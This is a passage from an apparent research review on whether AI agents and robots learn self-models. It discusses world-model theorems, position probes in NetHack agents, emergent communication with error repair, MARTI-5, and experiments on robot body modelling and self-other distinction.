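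A table cannot cover every possible goal, though. Cifuentes counts roughly 2 to the power 2,000 goals of depth 10 in this building, even if each goal offers only two alternatives. An agent that succeeds at nearly all of them must somehow compress the answers. One obvious way is to store the transition probabilities and compute with them, but the theorem does not show that this is the only way. The breadth of the agent's competence is therefore better evidence of a working model than the fact that someone can recover the probabilities.

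It is also unclear where the agent holds this information. Richens and colleagues argue that it must be in the activations, because the agent computes its policy from them. But their method combines the agent's responses to many goals, and during any one run the network has only one goal. Its activations may then carry only what that goal requires, with the rest stored in its weights. If so, a probe trained on a single task could miss most of the world model.

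The natural way to test whether the robot uses its encoding of the sticky door's probability is to change that encoding and check whether the robot's choices change across all the goals that involve the door. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly to such a change comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. That risk is real if researchers assume that the agent will adapt, but in the Othello experiments researchers measured whether the network adapted, and it could have failed. The Sokoban agent provides similar evidence, since changing its planning circuit changed its routes as predicted.

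### The agent's body as part of the state

In the world of twenty-five rooms, the state is the robot's position, so a model of that world predicts where the robot will be. But a self-model must also distinguish the robot from everything else.

Suppose a second robot wanders through the building at random. Each state now consists of two positions, and the transition probabilities show that only one of them depends on the agent's moves. Someone who recovered those probabilities could work out which robot was the agent. The theorem does not require the agent to make this comparison, or to have anything in its network that marks one position as its own. It may do just as well by treating both as facts about the building. (Experiments with robots have measured how much a learned model of the body helps.)

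The theorems do not cover the agent's internal workings either, unless the state includes them. If the state included the robot's battery charge, the robot would have to predict the charge to achieve goals that depended on it. But as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states if its goals never depend on the difference.

Nayebi proves that memory must track changing conditions if the same test calls for opposite bets under different conditions. The paper compares the resulting long-lasting variables to the role of emotions, which affect behaviour across many tasks. These variables still describe the conditions the agent faces and need not represent the agent itself.

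The theorem of Virgo and colleagues has a more surprising gap. Even when it is applied to an animal that regulates its own body temperature, the resulting model is of the environment, not the animal's body, because in the theorem, an agent's states always count as beliefs about what is outside the agent.

The world-model theorems also take the agent's actions as given. A transition probability describes what happens if the robot moves east, and Nayebi's tests specify every move in advance. The agent never has to predict its own decisions, so anyone arguing that it needs a self-model must also explain why it would have to predict them.

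### Learners that affect their own inputs

An agent may need to model itself because its decisions affect what it observes next. *Intuitive Self-Models* (Byrnes, 2024) develops this idea for the human brain. On this account, the brain has a general learning algorithm that builds models to predict incoming data, and it also learns to predict when its own concepts will become active. In a purely passive observer, only something outside, such as a street, would activate the concept "car", so the algorithm would need to model only the outside world. But a person who can act may also think of a car because they have decided to go for a drive. To predict that, the algorithm needs a model of what is happening inside the person.

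Byrnes argues that any system with a general predictive learning algorithm and actions of its own has this incentive. The argument assumes that the system tries to predict its own concepts as well as its sensory input. Byrnes claims only an incentive, and accepts that a learning algorithm may fail to find a pattern that would help it.

An agent that has to predict only its sensory inputs has a weaker incentive to model itself. A plan to fetch a screwdriver makes the agent more likely to see one, so representing the plan improves its predictions, while an idle thought about a screwdriver has no such effect. Training on sensory prediction would therefore favour a model of the plans that affect later inputs rather than a complete model of the agent's mind.

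What an agent has to model also depends on its training set-up. A language model learning from existing text is close to the passive observer, because its guesses do not change the next word in the text. Other agents, such as Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's, receive their next movement as an input and have to predict only its consequences. If the designers withhold that input, the agent also has to predict which movement it will choose.

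iCog's *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* presents a stronger version of the argument. In predictive processing, a theory on which the brain's main function is to reduce errors in its predictions, the brain has to model the causes of its sensory signals. The agent is one of those causes, so a self-model is required. But the robot in a building with a second robot shows what is missing here. A learner could model the effects of its movements accurately and still have nothing that groups them together as its own.

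### Agents that predict their own actions

The presence of other agents can give an agent another reason to predict itself. If agent A acts on its expectation of what agent B will do, B can predict A better by considering how B appears to A. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a mathematical theory around this problem. Its "embedded" agents consider hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, and predict both their next observation and their own next action. Standard reinforcement learning theory instead treats the agent's policy as separate from the world it acts in.

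This lets an agent use its own behaviour as evidence about others. Suppose an agent plays one round of a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the copy does. An embedded agent may instead believe that the copy will make the same choice with probability q. It expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

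This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world. Under causal decision theory, its main rival, only an action's effects matter, so an agent should defect even against an exact copy of itself. The benefit of self-prediction in this example therefore depends partly on which theory of rational choice is right, and also on the two agents being similar.

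Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agent's predictions become accurate if the true universe, including the agent itself, is among the hypotheses the agent starts with. This condition is demanding because the hypotheses must include other agents that are predicting the first agent. They use an idealised mathematical device called a reflective oracle to satisfy this condition while also covering every computable universe.

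Agents in this theory are designed to predict themselves, so the theory does not show that an ordinary agent would learn to do so as a by-product. Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between such agents and current ones based on large pretrained models, which can predict both actions and observations. But the predicted actions may not be the agent's own. For instance, the sequence models of Kobayashi and colleagues learned to predict the actions of recorded experts.

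Even predicting its own actions may require little of an agent. A policy already assigns a probability to each possible next action, so every agent can predict its next move in a trivial sense. It is harder for an agent to predict, before working out the decision, what it will do ten moves from now or would do in a room it has never entered.

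## What counts as a self-model

An agent that can predict its own next move represents something about itself, but only in the thinnest sense. Researchers use the word "self-model" for at least six richer things. For the robot in the twenty-five rooms, each would be a different ability:

| What the self-model is about | What the robot could do |
|---|---|
| Its location | Keep track of which room it is in |
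| Its body | Predict how far a turn of its wheels will carry it |
| Itself as opposed to others | Tell which of two robots on a camera image it is |
| Its own knowledge | Estimate whether it can find the dock from an unfamiliar room |
| Its internal states | Report which route it is currently planning |
| Itself as a topic of communication | Send a signal that means "my battery is low" |

An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. A robot can keep track of its room without any model of its wheels, and a robot that accurately judges its chances of finding the dock may be unable to recognise itself in a camera image. Researchers therefore need different experiments for each ability. For example, mirror tests can check whether a robot recognises its own body, and concept injection can check whether a language model can report its internal states.

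Work on language models often uses "self-model" in the sense concerned with knowledge. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating agents built on these models, uses the term for an agent's model of its own capabilities, uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge. It describes the self-models of current agents as fragmentary.

Even the narrower terms vary in meaning. *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction* (Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reserves "self–other distinction" for separating one's own mental life from that of other selves. *Building a robotic self* (Butz, Hafner and Lanillos, 2026) also uses the term for a robot's ability to tell its own movements from those of other robots. This simpler ability is the one that matters for most learning agents.

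### Three conditions and four test cases

A representation inside an agent is a self-model to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. Tracking: it carries information about the agent and changes when the agent does.
2. Distinction: it differs from the agent's representations of similar things that are not the agent.
3. Use: the agent relies on it for prediction or control, so changing it changes what the agent does.

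The tracking and use conditions apply the decoding and intervention conditions for concepts to the agent itself. The distinction condition is specific to selves, and most candidates fail it.

A thermostat's state tracks the temperature of the room, which is not a fact about the thermostat. If it also has a sensor that switches the heater off when the heater gets too hot, it tracks part of its own machinery and uses the result. But it can't distinguish its own heater from any other, so if an electrician connected the sensor to the neighbour's heater by mistake, the thermostat would respond to that heater in the same way.

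The "you are here" mark on a wall map is correct for everyone who stands in front of it, but it does not track the reader. If someone hangs the map elsewhere, the mark becomes wrong. The dot on a phone's map moves with the phone, but if the screen also shows dots for three friends, the owner still has to know which dot is theirs. *Precis for Situated Self*, a summary of a philosophical book, describes self-locating thoughts as relating reflexive representations (such as "here") to non-reflexive ones (such as a map). For a robot, the link would be between "room 7" on its map and the place where its next move will start.

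Many game-playing agents receive an image with themselves always at the centre. The symbol at the centre stays the same wherever the agent goes and whatever happens to it, so it carries no information and isn't a built-in self, even though it looks like one. The agent doesn't need to represent itself either, because the image already shows where everything is relative to it. If the goal appears two squares up, the agent can learn to go up.

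In the hardest case, two identical robots are in the building and both receive the same picture from an overhead camera. A robot that represents "one robot in room 7, one in room 12" has an accurate model of the world but still can't choose a move towards the dock, because the right move depends on which robot it is. It can find out by moving. If it goes east while the other robot picks one of four directions at random, and all the doors are open, both will go east one time in four. After three moves, the probability that it still can't tell is (1/4)³, or about 1.6%. This method fails for exact copies that choose without randomness, since both would always make the same move when given the same picture.

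Butz and colleagues propose a test that works on the same principle. They argue that a minimal robotic self must answer two questions, "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" In the test, an agent with a poor sense of its own posture sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, and a hammer appears over one. The agent should raise a finger to learn which arm is its own, and then move that arm away only if the hammer is above it. An agent that did this reliably would meet all three conditions, at least for its arm.

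### Position probes in NetHack rooms

Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Probing for consciousness in machines*, looked for self-models and world models in agents trained on NetHack, a dungeon game. The agent started at a random place in a room of 15 by 15 squares and had to find a staircase. It earned 1 point for reaching the staircase and lost 0.001 points for each step.

There were four kinds of room. The "random" room had no monsters or traps, "monster" had three monsters, and "trap" had fifteen invisible traps that teleport the agent to a random free square. "Ultimate" had both monsters and traps and was dark, so the agent could observe only the adjacent squares, according to MiniHack's *Room* documentation.

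After training, the researchers recorded each agent's activations and position at 230,000 moments and trained probes to read its row and its column. The table gives the highest average accuracy that any probe reached for each agent:

| Agent's input and memory | Chance | Random | Monster | Trap | Ultimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map and 9×9 view, no memory | 6.7% | – | – | 8.8% | 35.1% |
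| 5×5 view, with LSTM memory | 9.1% | 37.4% | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.4% |
| 3×3 view, with LSTM memory | 7.7% | 59.7% | 54.7% | 36.3% | 30.4% |

The chance levels come from the preprint *Probing for Consciousness in Machines* (Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues, 2024). With 15 possible rows, a random guess is right 6.7% of the time. For the agents with memory, the researchers excluded squares from which the agent could see a wall, which left 11 rows for the larger view and 13 for the smaller one. The probes read rows and columns separately, so 67.4% is their accuracy per coordinate. If row and column errors were independent, the probes would locate the exact square about 45% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance.

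Random guessing is also too low a baseline, because an agent doesn't spend equal time in every row. If it takes one step per row between a random start and a random goal, it is in the middle row about 9.4% of the time, so a probe could score 9.4% by always answering "middle". The 8.8% on the trap map may therefore not be evidence that the probe found the agent's row. The agent did have that information, since its input included the whole map with the agent on it, so the probe probably failed to extract it.

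The results for agents with memory are well above any such baseline. Their current view contained no walls, so information about their position had to come mostly from what they had seen and done earlier. This conclusion depends on the test setup rather than a comparison of agents with and without memory, because the researchers also changed the view, the permitted moves and the squares tested between the first experiment and the second.

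The differences between maps are hard to interpret. Shrinking the view raised accuracy on the empty map from 37.4% to 59.7% but lowered it on the monster map from 67.4% to 54.7%. Each agent generated its own test data by playing, and an agent that always sweeps a room in the same pattern is easier to locate than one that wanders. Immertreu and colleagues suggest testing all the agents on the same map. The accuracies varied little when they retrained the probes, but that does not show how much the accuracies would change with a newly trained agent.

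### Position is not yet a self

Immertreu and colleagues state in their abstract that the agent can form "rudimentary world and self models", but their evidence supports much less. They report no probe on an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the probes' accuracy is due to training. They also leave interventions to future work, so it is unclear whether the agent uses the information the probes decode.

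Their results also provide no evidence about distinction, because an agent's position in a room is as much a fact about the room as about the agent. On the monster map, they could have also probed for the monsters' positions and tested whether the network handles the agent's position differently. They concede that future research has to separate self-models from world models, and suggest giving agents internal variables to monitor, such as hit points. By their definition, a self-model processes perceptions of the agent's internal state. But they had removed the part of the standard network that reads the game's status line, so these agents received no hit points or similar readings.

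Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, interpret the results more cautiously. They say the agents have representations relevant to modelling the world and possibly to locating themselves, but not yet a full self-model. Location is the only one of the six kinds that these experiments address, and they show only that it can be decoded.

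### Agents that have to talk about themselves

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, gave agents a reason to represent themselves and a similar other. Two agents play a cooperative game of ten steps. Each has a private state, which is 0, 1 or 2 and visible to it only at the first step, and a context number. At every step, each agent must give one answer that depends on its own state and one that depends on its partner's. The correct answer about the partner is

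(sⱼ + cᵢ + t) mod 3

where sⱼ is the partner's state, cᵢ is the agent's own context and t is the step. If the partner's state is 2, the context is 4 and the step is 3, the sum is 9 and the answer is 0. An agent can't work this out without hearing from its partner. It can send one of six tokens at each step or stay silent, and nobody assigned the tokens a meaning.

Ten pairs of agents learned the game from reward. They answered the question about the partner correctly 91.1% of the time with messages and 33.3% without. No two pairs developed the same code. In 51 of 90 combinations of agents from different pairs, the messages hurt performance overall.

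The messages are about the sender but refer to it only weakly. The receiver always knows who sent a message, so the code needs no word for "I". Wu and Xiao consider this result a predictable effect of the task and note that a thermometer's reading also depends on the thermometer's state.

The agents also remembered their own state. A probe read it from their activations with 100% accuracy at all ten steps, although it appeared in the input only at the first. Probe accuracy for the partner's state started at chance and reached 99.9% after two exchanges of messages. The agents answered the question about their own state correctly 97.5% of the time, so they were using what they remembered. They had to keep two states of the same kind apart and use each for a different answer, which is partial evidence of distinction. But the input made this easier, because their own state and their partner's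 messages arrived on separate lines.

### Noticing a garbled message

Wu and Xiao got a less predictable result about errors when they added an echo that returned each agent's message to it one step later. Noise replaced the message with a random token 25% of the time. Speaking also carried a small penalty, so the agents tended to stay silent unless a message was worth sending.

After a corrupted echo, the sender became 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step, while the receiver's probability of speaking changed by only 0.1 points. The sender's probability rose in all ten pairs, though by only 1.4 points in one. Pairs trained without an echo communicated almost as well but showed no such response, so success at the task did not require it.

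To notice an error, an agent needs some record of the message it meant to send. A probe could read the intended token from the agent's activations with 100% accuracy, but this is weak evidence of such a record because the token is the network's own output. A better test changed either the outgoing token or only its echo. The agents' response was 14.1 points in both cases. When the outgoing token changed, the echo matched what the partner received but not what the sender intended, so the sender was responding to a mismatch with its intention.

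A sceptic could still say that the designers supplied an error signal and the agents learned to use it. Wu and Xiao ran several controls to separate what they had supplied from what the agents learned. In the yoked control, ten pairs trained with an echo line that carried each agent's own message from a different episode, so it had the same mix of tokens and silences as a real echo but was unrelated to the current game. In the shuffled control, five pairs received both agents' messages in two unlabelled slots, in random order, so each agent had to work out which message was its own.

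The researchers then forced a mismatch at step 2 in the agent's copy of one message and measured the change in its probability of speaking next, in percentage points:

| Feedback during training | Own message changed | Partner's message changed |
|---|---|---|
| Echo of own message | +23.1 | −0.1 |
| None | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Own message from another episode (yoked) | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both messages, unlabelled (shuffled) | +23.5 | +7.0 |

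The yoked result rules out the possibility that any line carrying tokens would make agents speak more. It doesn't show that the agents represent the real echo as their own, since any learner should come to ignore an input that carries no information about the current game.

The shuffled result is more informative because the agents responded far more strongly to a change in their own message than to one in their partner's, although nothing in the input marked either as theirs. The gap was 16.5 points across all episodes and 19.4 points in episodes where both agents had spoken, so the agents were not just counting silences. Telling the two messages apart is a small version of the two-identical-robots problem, and the agents presumably solved it by comparing both tokens with a memory of what they had sent. They may also have had an easier clue if paired agents tended to use different tokens.

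### Does the correction help, and is it up to date?

A response to an error could be a useless reflex. To measure what it was worth, Wu and Xiao let the sender produce its next message after a mismatch, then changed only the copy that reached the receiver. The receiver got either the natural message or a control, which was silence or a token the same sender had used in another episode. They computed

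repair value = (R_mismatch,natural − R_mismatch,control) − (R_clean,natural − R_clean,control)

where R is the receiver's later accuracy about the sender's state. The second bracket subtracts what such a message would have been worth if nothing had gone wrong.

For a mismatch at step 2, the repair value was 7.5 points against silence and 7.9 against a token from another episode, and it was positive in all ten pairs. The response also weakened as corrections became less useful:

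| Step of the mismatch | Increase in speaking | Repair value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 points | 25.0 points |
| 2 | 16.2 points | 7.9 points |
| 3 | 2.6 points | 1.1 points |

By step 3 the receiver usually knows the sender's state already, so another message isn't worth sending. These figures come from games with no other noise. With the training level of noise, the repair value was 11.1 points for pairs with an echo, but also about 6 points for pairs with a yoked echo or none. A later message can evidently help even if the sender has not noticed an error, so the repair value alone is not evidence of self-monitoring.

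In the last control, an agent's state sometimes changed after the agent had sent a message about it. The change alone made the agent 52.3 percentage points more likely to speak, even without a mismatch. When a mismatch followed a change, the agent sent the token for its new state with a probability of 99.9%, rather than repeating its old message or copying the garbled echo. This figure covers only the 21.7% of cases in which these three options were different tokens, from four of the five pairs trained this way. In the original game, by contrast, the token agents re-sent matched the echoed one in 39% of cases, so the echo affected what they said as well as whether they spoke.

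Together, the controls make a reasonable case that these agents meet all three conditions for one narrow thing, their own latest message. Their record of it is up to date, they treat it differently from their partner's message, and it affects when they speak. The evidence that they use the record could be stronger, because the controls change what the agents receive or send but not the record itself. A more direct test would change the stored message inside the network and check whether a correct echo then triggers a correction.

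Wu and Xiao give a different reason for treating this as more than ordinary feedback, which is that a thermometer can't detect that its reading is wrong. A thermostat does compare a reading with a target, but people choose the target, while these agents learned for themselves what each message should be. Their response to errors was therefore less designed, and it does count as a by-product. But learning a target isn't enough for a self-model, because a thermostat that learned the ideal temperature from experience would still be regulating the room. The shuffled control is more relevant, because there the agents had to separate their own signal from a similar one.

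### An architecture built to find itself

Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, took the opposite approach and built the search for a self into the program. MARTI-5 plays the Atari games Pong and Breakout without a neural network. Its input is the 128 bytes of the game's memory, and nobody tells it which of them describe its own paddle. It takes the 10% of bytes that change most as candidates and asks of each one how much the program's last action helps to predict it:

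PMI = log₂ [P(wₙ | aₙ₋₁, wₙ₋₁) / P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)]

Here w is the value of the byte, a is the action, and PMI is pointwise mutual information, measured in bits. Suppose the program assigns its own paddle's next position a probability of 0.3 based on the last position alone, and 0.9 based on the last position and the action. The ratio is 3, so the score is about 1.6 bits. For the opponent's paddle, including the action makes almost no difference, so the ratio is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. After several thousand steps, MARTI-5 keeps the candidates that average at least 1 bit and deletes the rest.

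It then uses the survivors to act. One part of the program picks the most valuable next state of the game, and another chooses the action most likely to move the paddle to its position in that state. After 50,000 games, MARTI-5 lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points, compared with 20.4 for random play and 15.8 for MARTI-4, an earlier version that could not search for itself. Pivovarov and Shumsky write that MARTI-5 beat average human performance in both games. Their figures support this for Breakout, where it scored 50 and humans scored 31, but not for Pong, where humans lost by only 3 points. They attribute the improvement over MARTI-4 to separating self from world, although a version of MARTI-5 with the search switched off would be a fairer comparison.

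MARTI-5's designers expect the objection that finding a few controllable bytes is "mere agent localization". They reply that the agent in these games has no body beyond its paddle, so there is nothing else to find. This is fair for Pong, where the paddle's byte tracks the agent, differs from the opponent's and guides every confident move. MARTI-5 therefore meets the three conditions more plainly than the NetHack agents do, but it learned only which byte to choose. The designers chose the test for selfhood, its threshold and what to do with the result. The test also equates the self with whatever the agent controls, which would fail in richer settings. If a robot could open a door by remote control, the door might pass the test as easily as the robot's wheels.

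### What the researchers say about consciousness

All three groups relate their work to consciousness, but none claims to have built a conscious agent. Immertreu and colleagues draw on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who holds that basic consciousness depends on relating a representation of one's own bodily state to a representation of the world. They treat such models as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and warn against reading their findings as evidence of it. Wu and Xiao suspend judgement about experience and say that, to their knowledge, their results do not satisfy the full requirements of any theory of consciousness. Pivovarov and Shumsky call the ability to tell self from world necessary but insufficient for self-awareness. The experiments could not establish whether an agent is conscious, because they measure what information it has and how it uses that information,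 and theories of consciousness disagree about whether this can ever be enough for experience. Shared terms can obscure the difference between function and experience. Butz and colleagues define a robot's "minimal self" by its functions and set experience aside. *Aidification of the self* explains that phenomenologists use the same term for the sense that an experience is one's own, which presupposes that there is an experience.

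## How robots learn their own bodies and tell them from others

A robot has limbs that move relative to each other, some of which may break, whereas the agents that had to find or describe themselves in games had hardly any body. To reach for a cup, a robot needs to predict where its hand will be for any set of joint angles.

Engineers usually program a robot's knowledge of its own body by hand. A self-modelling robot learns it by moving and comparing what its cameras or other sensors record with its proprioception, the readings from its own joints. In nearly every case below, the designers chose a training objective that requires a body model, so the robot learns only the model's contents, and the model is not a by-product of other training. The cases differ in how much else the designers supplied.

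### Working out a shape from a few movements

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, described a four-legged robot that inferred its own structure, used the result to walk, and found another way to walk after losing part of a leg. The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot* describes the procedure, which runs as a loop:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records two angles of tilt.
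2. Its program creates a set of candidate models, each describing a body that might have produced the tilts recorded so far.
3. The program searches for the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagree most, and the robot carries it out.
4. The program selects the candidates that best fit all the readings, varies them, and goes back to step 3.

Suppose three candidate models are left. If the robot lifts a front leg, they predict tilts of 4°, 5° and 4°, so the result would hardly help to choose between them. If it swings a back leg outwards, they predict −10°, 3° and 12°. The second movement is the better test because the measured tilt can match at most one candidate. After the robot loses part of a leg, its old model predicts the wrong tilts, and the same loop finds a model that fits the damaged body.

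Choosing movements this way keeps their number small. Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged planetary rover could not safely make hundreds of thousands of trial movements, since it might make the damage worse or fall off a cliff. A damaged robot can also search directly for a policy that still works, without building a self-model. But *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that such methods often rely on the damaged robot still behaving much like a simulation of the intact one, while self-modelling can handle very large changes.

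Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the origins of self-modeling*, point out that Bongard and colleagues gave the robot a physics simulator in which to build and test candidate models of its body. So the designers supplied the mechanics by hand, and the robot learned which body it had. It tracked that body and used the model to walk, which met two of the three conditions for a self-model. The tilt readings came from its own body, so it never had to tell that body from another.

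### From outlines to joint axes

Later researchers replaced the simulator with neural networks. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a 2019 model by Kwiatkowski and Lipson was accurate enough to plan various tasks, though for a much simpler robot. By 2025, Hu and colleagues had a model that learned the shape of a four-jointed arm from camera images. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) describes its three networks. One encodes positions in space, one encodes the joint angles, and the third combines the two to predict the arm's shape.

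This model learned from outlines of the arm, which the program extracted by colour against a plain white background. When Rezvani and colleagues added blur or noise to the images, the model's predictions became much worse, and when they used a colourful background, the extraction failed. They restored most of the accuracy by cleaning up the images and using a trained network to pick out the robot. In the original setup, colour determined what counted as part of the body before the model began learning. Rezvani and colleagues printed the base of their own copy of the arm in white so that the program would leave it out.

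A network of this kind can predict where the arm is without containing an explicit description of its joints. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, published in October, recover the joint axes themselves, the lines around which the joints turn. Their model represents the robot as a cloud of small coloured blobs, each assigned to one rigid part. The position of part l is

T_l(q) = ∏ⱼ exp(ξ̂ⱼ qⱼ)

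where qⱼ is the angle of joint j, ξ̂ⱼ describes its axis, and the product runs over the joints between the base and the part. Each factor is the movement that one joint causes, so a finger's position combines the movements of the shoulder, elbow and wrist.

The robot finds each joint's axis by moving one joint at a time. If only the elbow turns, the hand travels along an arc around the elbow's axis, and measurements of the hand's position and orientation are enough to calculate where that axis lies. The calculated axes were off by an average of 0.045° on a simulated arm with seven joints and 0.097° on a simulated four-legged robot with twelve. They lay about half a millimetre from the true axes in both cases.

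On a real arm, the learned model's predictions of the hand's position had a median error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for predictions from the arm's nominal specifications after calibration. But the learned model was less accurate for reaching on the twelve targets that the arm could reach with either model, with a median error of 6.0 mm compared with 4.8 mm for the nominal one.

Chen and Tan showed that a body model can reproduce a robot's appearance well and still be badly wrong about where its hand is, so picture quality alone is not enough to check a model. They compared two models of the simulated arm that were identical except for their joint axes, which came from images in one model and from measurements of the hand in the other. The two models produced pictures of nearly equal quality, and which one scored better depended on whether the background was white or black. But the average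 error in predicting the hand's position was 34.19 mm with the axes from images and 2.49 mm with the axes from hand measurements.

Planning inside the model does not reveal the error either. With both models, the planner found joint angles that should have put the hand within about 0.03 mm of the target. When the simulated arm moved to those angles, the hand missed by 7.6 mm with the image-based axes and by 2.3 mm with the measured ones.

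Chen and Tan supplied calibrated cameras, outlines of the robot and the order in which its joints connect. The hand measurements also came from outside the robot, from the simulator or a camera tracking a marker. Training determined the axes, the appearance and which blobs belong to which parts, so this is a module with learned contents.

### Does a more complex body make a self-model more useful?

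Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested whether self-models help more as bodies get more complicated. They used six simulated robots and measured complexity by degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways a body can move. For each robot, they compared two ways to train a policy from the same amount of experience. The first applied ordinary reinforcement learning directly to the experience. The second trained a network on random movements to predict the robot's next state, then trained the policy using that network as a simulator.

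With 1,000 recorded states, the percentage improvement from the self-model rose roughly linearly with the number of degrees of freedom (R² = 0.90). On a real robot with twelve motors and 6,000 recorded states, the improvement was 3,000%.

Both figures need careful interpretation. The graph has only six points, one for each robot, and a humanoid not only has more joints than a simpler robot but also falls over more easily. Percentages also become very large when the baseline method barely works. In the video of the real robot, the version without a self-model never walks, so "3,000%" mostly means that one method worked and the other did not.

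It is also unclear how much the result has to do with selves. The experiment compared learning with a predictive model to learning without one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from separating a model of the self from a model of everything else, but they did not test a model that mixed the two. The separation came from the inputs they chose, which were joint positions and speeds and the body's velocity and tilt. Their better evidence for a separate body model is that the simulated robot could reuse it. After learning to walk, the robot learned to jump inside the same model without collecting new data, although the researchers had to supply the new reward.

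### A humanoid on its back

Before a body model can learn from a robot's outline, something has to separate the robot from its surroundings. In November 2026, Manneschi and colleagues proposed a way, based on how infants watch their own hands, for a robot to learn that separation. Their robot is a simulated humanoid that lies on its back, like a baby, under a rotating mobile of coloured boxes. It moves its hands towards random targets while a camera in its head records its arms, its torso and the mobile. The designers programmed the targets and the controller that moves the arms.

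The first layer of the model looks for correlations between vision and proprioception. It compresses the camera image x and the joint readings s into two codes:

z_self = α E₁(x) + (1 − α) E₂(s)

z_world = E₃(x)

The E terms are neural networks, and α changes at random during training so that the self code can work from either sense. Further networks, D₁ and D₂, turn the codes back into pictures, and a mask m combines them into one image:

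x̂ = m · D₁(z_self) + (1 − m) · D₂(z_world)

The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, calculated from the picture that the self code produces. Training penalises differences between x̂ and the real image. It also requires the self code to reproduce the joint readings, and this separates the arm from the mobile. The arm's appearance depends on its joint angles, so a description of its posture helps reproduce both the image and the readings. The mobile turns regardless of the joints, so information about it doesn't help reproduce the readings.

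Training started with the world code switched off for 10,000 rounds, which forced the self code to find a rough outline of the body. Both codes then learned together. By the end, the self code reproduced the arms and hands, and the world code reproduced the mobile. The self code worked nearly as well from the camera alone as from the joint readings. The split was least clean at the torso, part of which also appeared in the world picture. The torso hardly moves, so there is little correlation to link it to the robot.

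The second layer predicts how the self code will change:

dẑ/dt = h(ẑ, a)

where ẑ is the predicted self code, a is the intended hand movement and h is another network. Adding up these small changes gives a forecast, which the first layer converts into a picture of the body and a set of joint readings. The pictures still matched the true outline of the body at nearly 90% of the scored pixels 100 steps ahead. The joint forecasts were fairly accurate for about 20 steps and then tended to underestimate the movement. The model does not try to predict the mobile.

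Manneschi and colleagues report that the second layer learns faster with the first already in place. They could not simply remove the first layer, because the second takes the self code as its input, so they changed how the first layer was trained:

| Training | Separation of body and surroundings | Prediction of joint readings |
|---|---|---|
| First layer first, then frozen (standard) | Good | Good |
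| No head start for the self code | Failed | Adequate |
| Both layers from the start | Worse when using the camera alone | About the same |
| Both layers from the start, with prediction errors also adjusting the first | Better | Better |
| Standard, without joint readings as input | Poor | Much worse |
| Both adjusted by prediction errors, without joint readings as input | Poor | Surprisingly good |

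The fully joint method in the fourth row was the most accurate, but the standard method needed about 98% fewer arithmetic operations. The advantage of learning in stages is therefore that it takes less computation.

The table also weakens the idea that a robot has to separate itself from the world before it can predict itself. In the second row, nearly the whole scene ended up in the world code, yet the self code could still predict the joints. The last row shows a similar result. Freezing the first layer reduces the training the second needs, but much of that reduction might remain even if the first layer had learned no boundary between body and world.

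The boundary between self and world is also heavily designed. Manneschi and colleagues built one code for the self and one for the world, required only the self code to reproduce the joint readings, and gave it a head start. Training determined which pixels went to each code. In this report's terms, this is a module with learned contents, trained on an added objective.

### Which body is mine?

The mobile looks nothing like a robot, so it is fairly easy to tell apart from one. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a harder problem, similar to the one with two identical robots under an overhead camera. An external camera films a humanoid and one other body, and an existing image-recognition program extracts an outline of each. The robot has its 29 joint angles and the direction it is facing,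 but no label showing which outline is its own and no description of its shape.

Chen and colleagues' method relies on timing. The robot's current joint angles should fit one of the outlines in the current image, but probably neither outline in an image from another moment. One network turns the joint angles into a list of numbers f, and another does the same for each outline, after adjusting for its position and size. The similarity sₖ between f and outline k then determines how much weight the outline gets:

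αₖ = exp(sₖ/0.003) / [exp(s₁/0.003) + exp(s₂/0.003)]

Dividing by such a small number makes the choice nearly all-or-nothing. If the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, the first outline gets 97% of the weight. The weighted average of the two outlines' codes is b, a summary of the image. Training takes 32 moments at a time and minimises

−log [exp(f·bᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(f·bⱼ/τ)]

where bᵢ comes from the same moment as f, the sum covers all 32 images, and τ is a small constant. This is a contrastive objective, meaning that it rewards matching the joint angles to the right image among the alternatives. The other body's outline contains no reliable information about the robot's joints, so the network does best if it puts the weight on the robot's own outline. It learns to choose correctly although nobody ever marks a choice as right or wrong.

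On images kept out of training, the method chose the robot's outline almost every time:

| Method | Beside a human | Beside an identical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' full method | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Same networks, averaging the two similarities | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |

Guessing would score 50%. The two general-purpose models had no practice with this robot, so the comparison shows that the task requires experience with that particular body, but gives little evidence about which kind of system learns it better.

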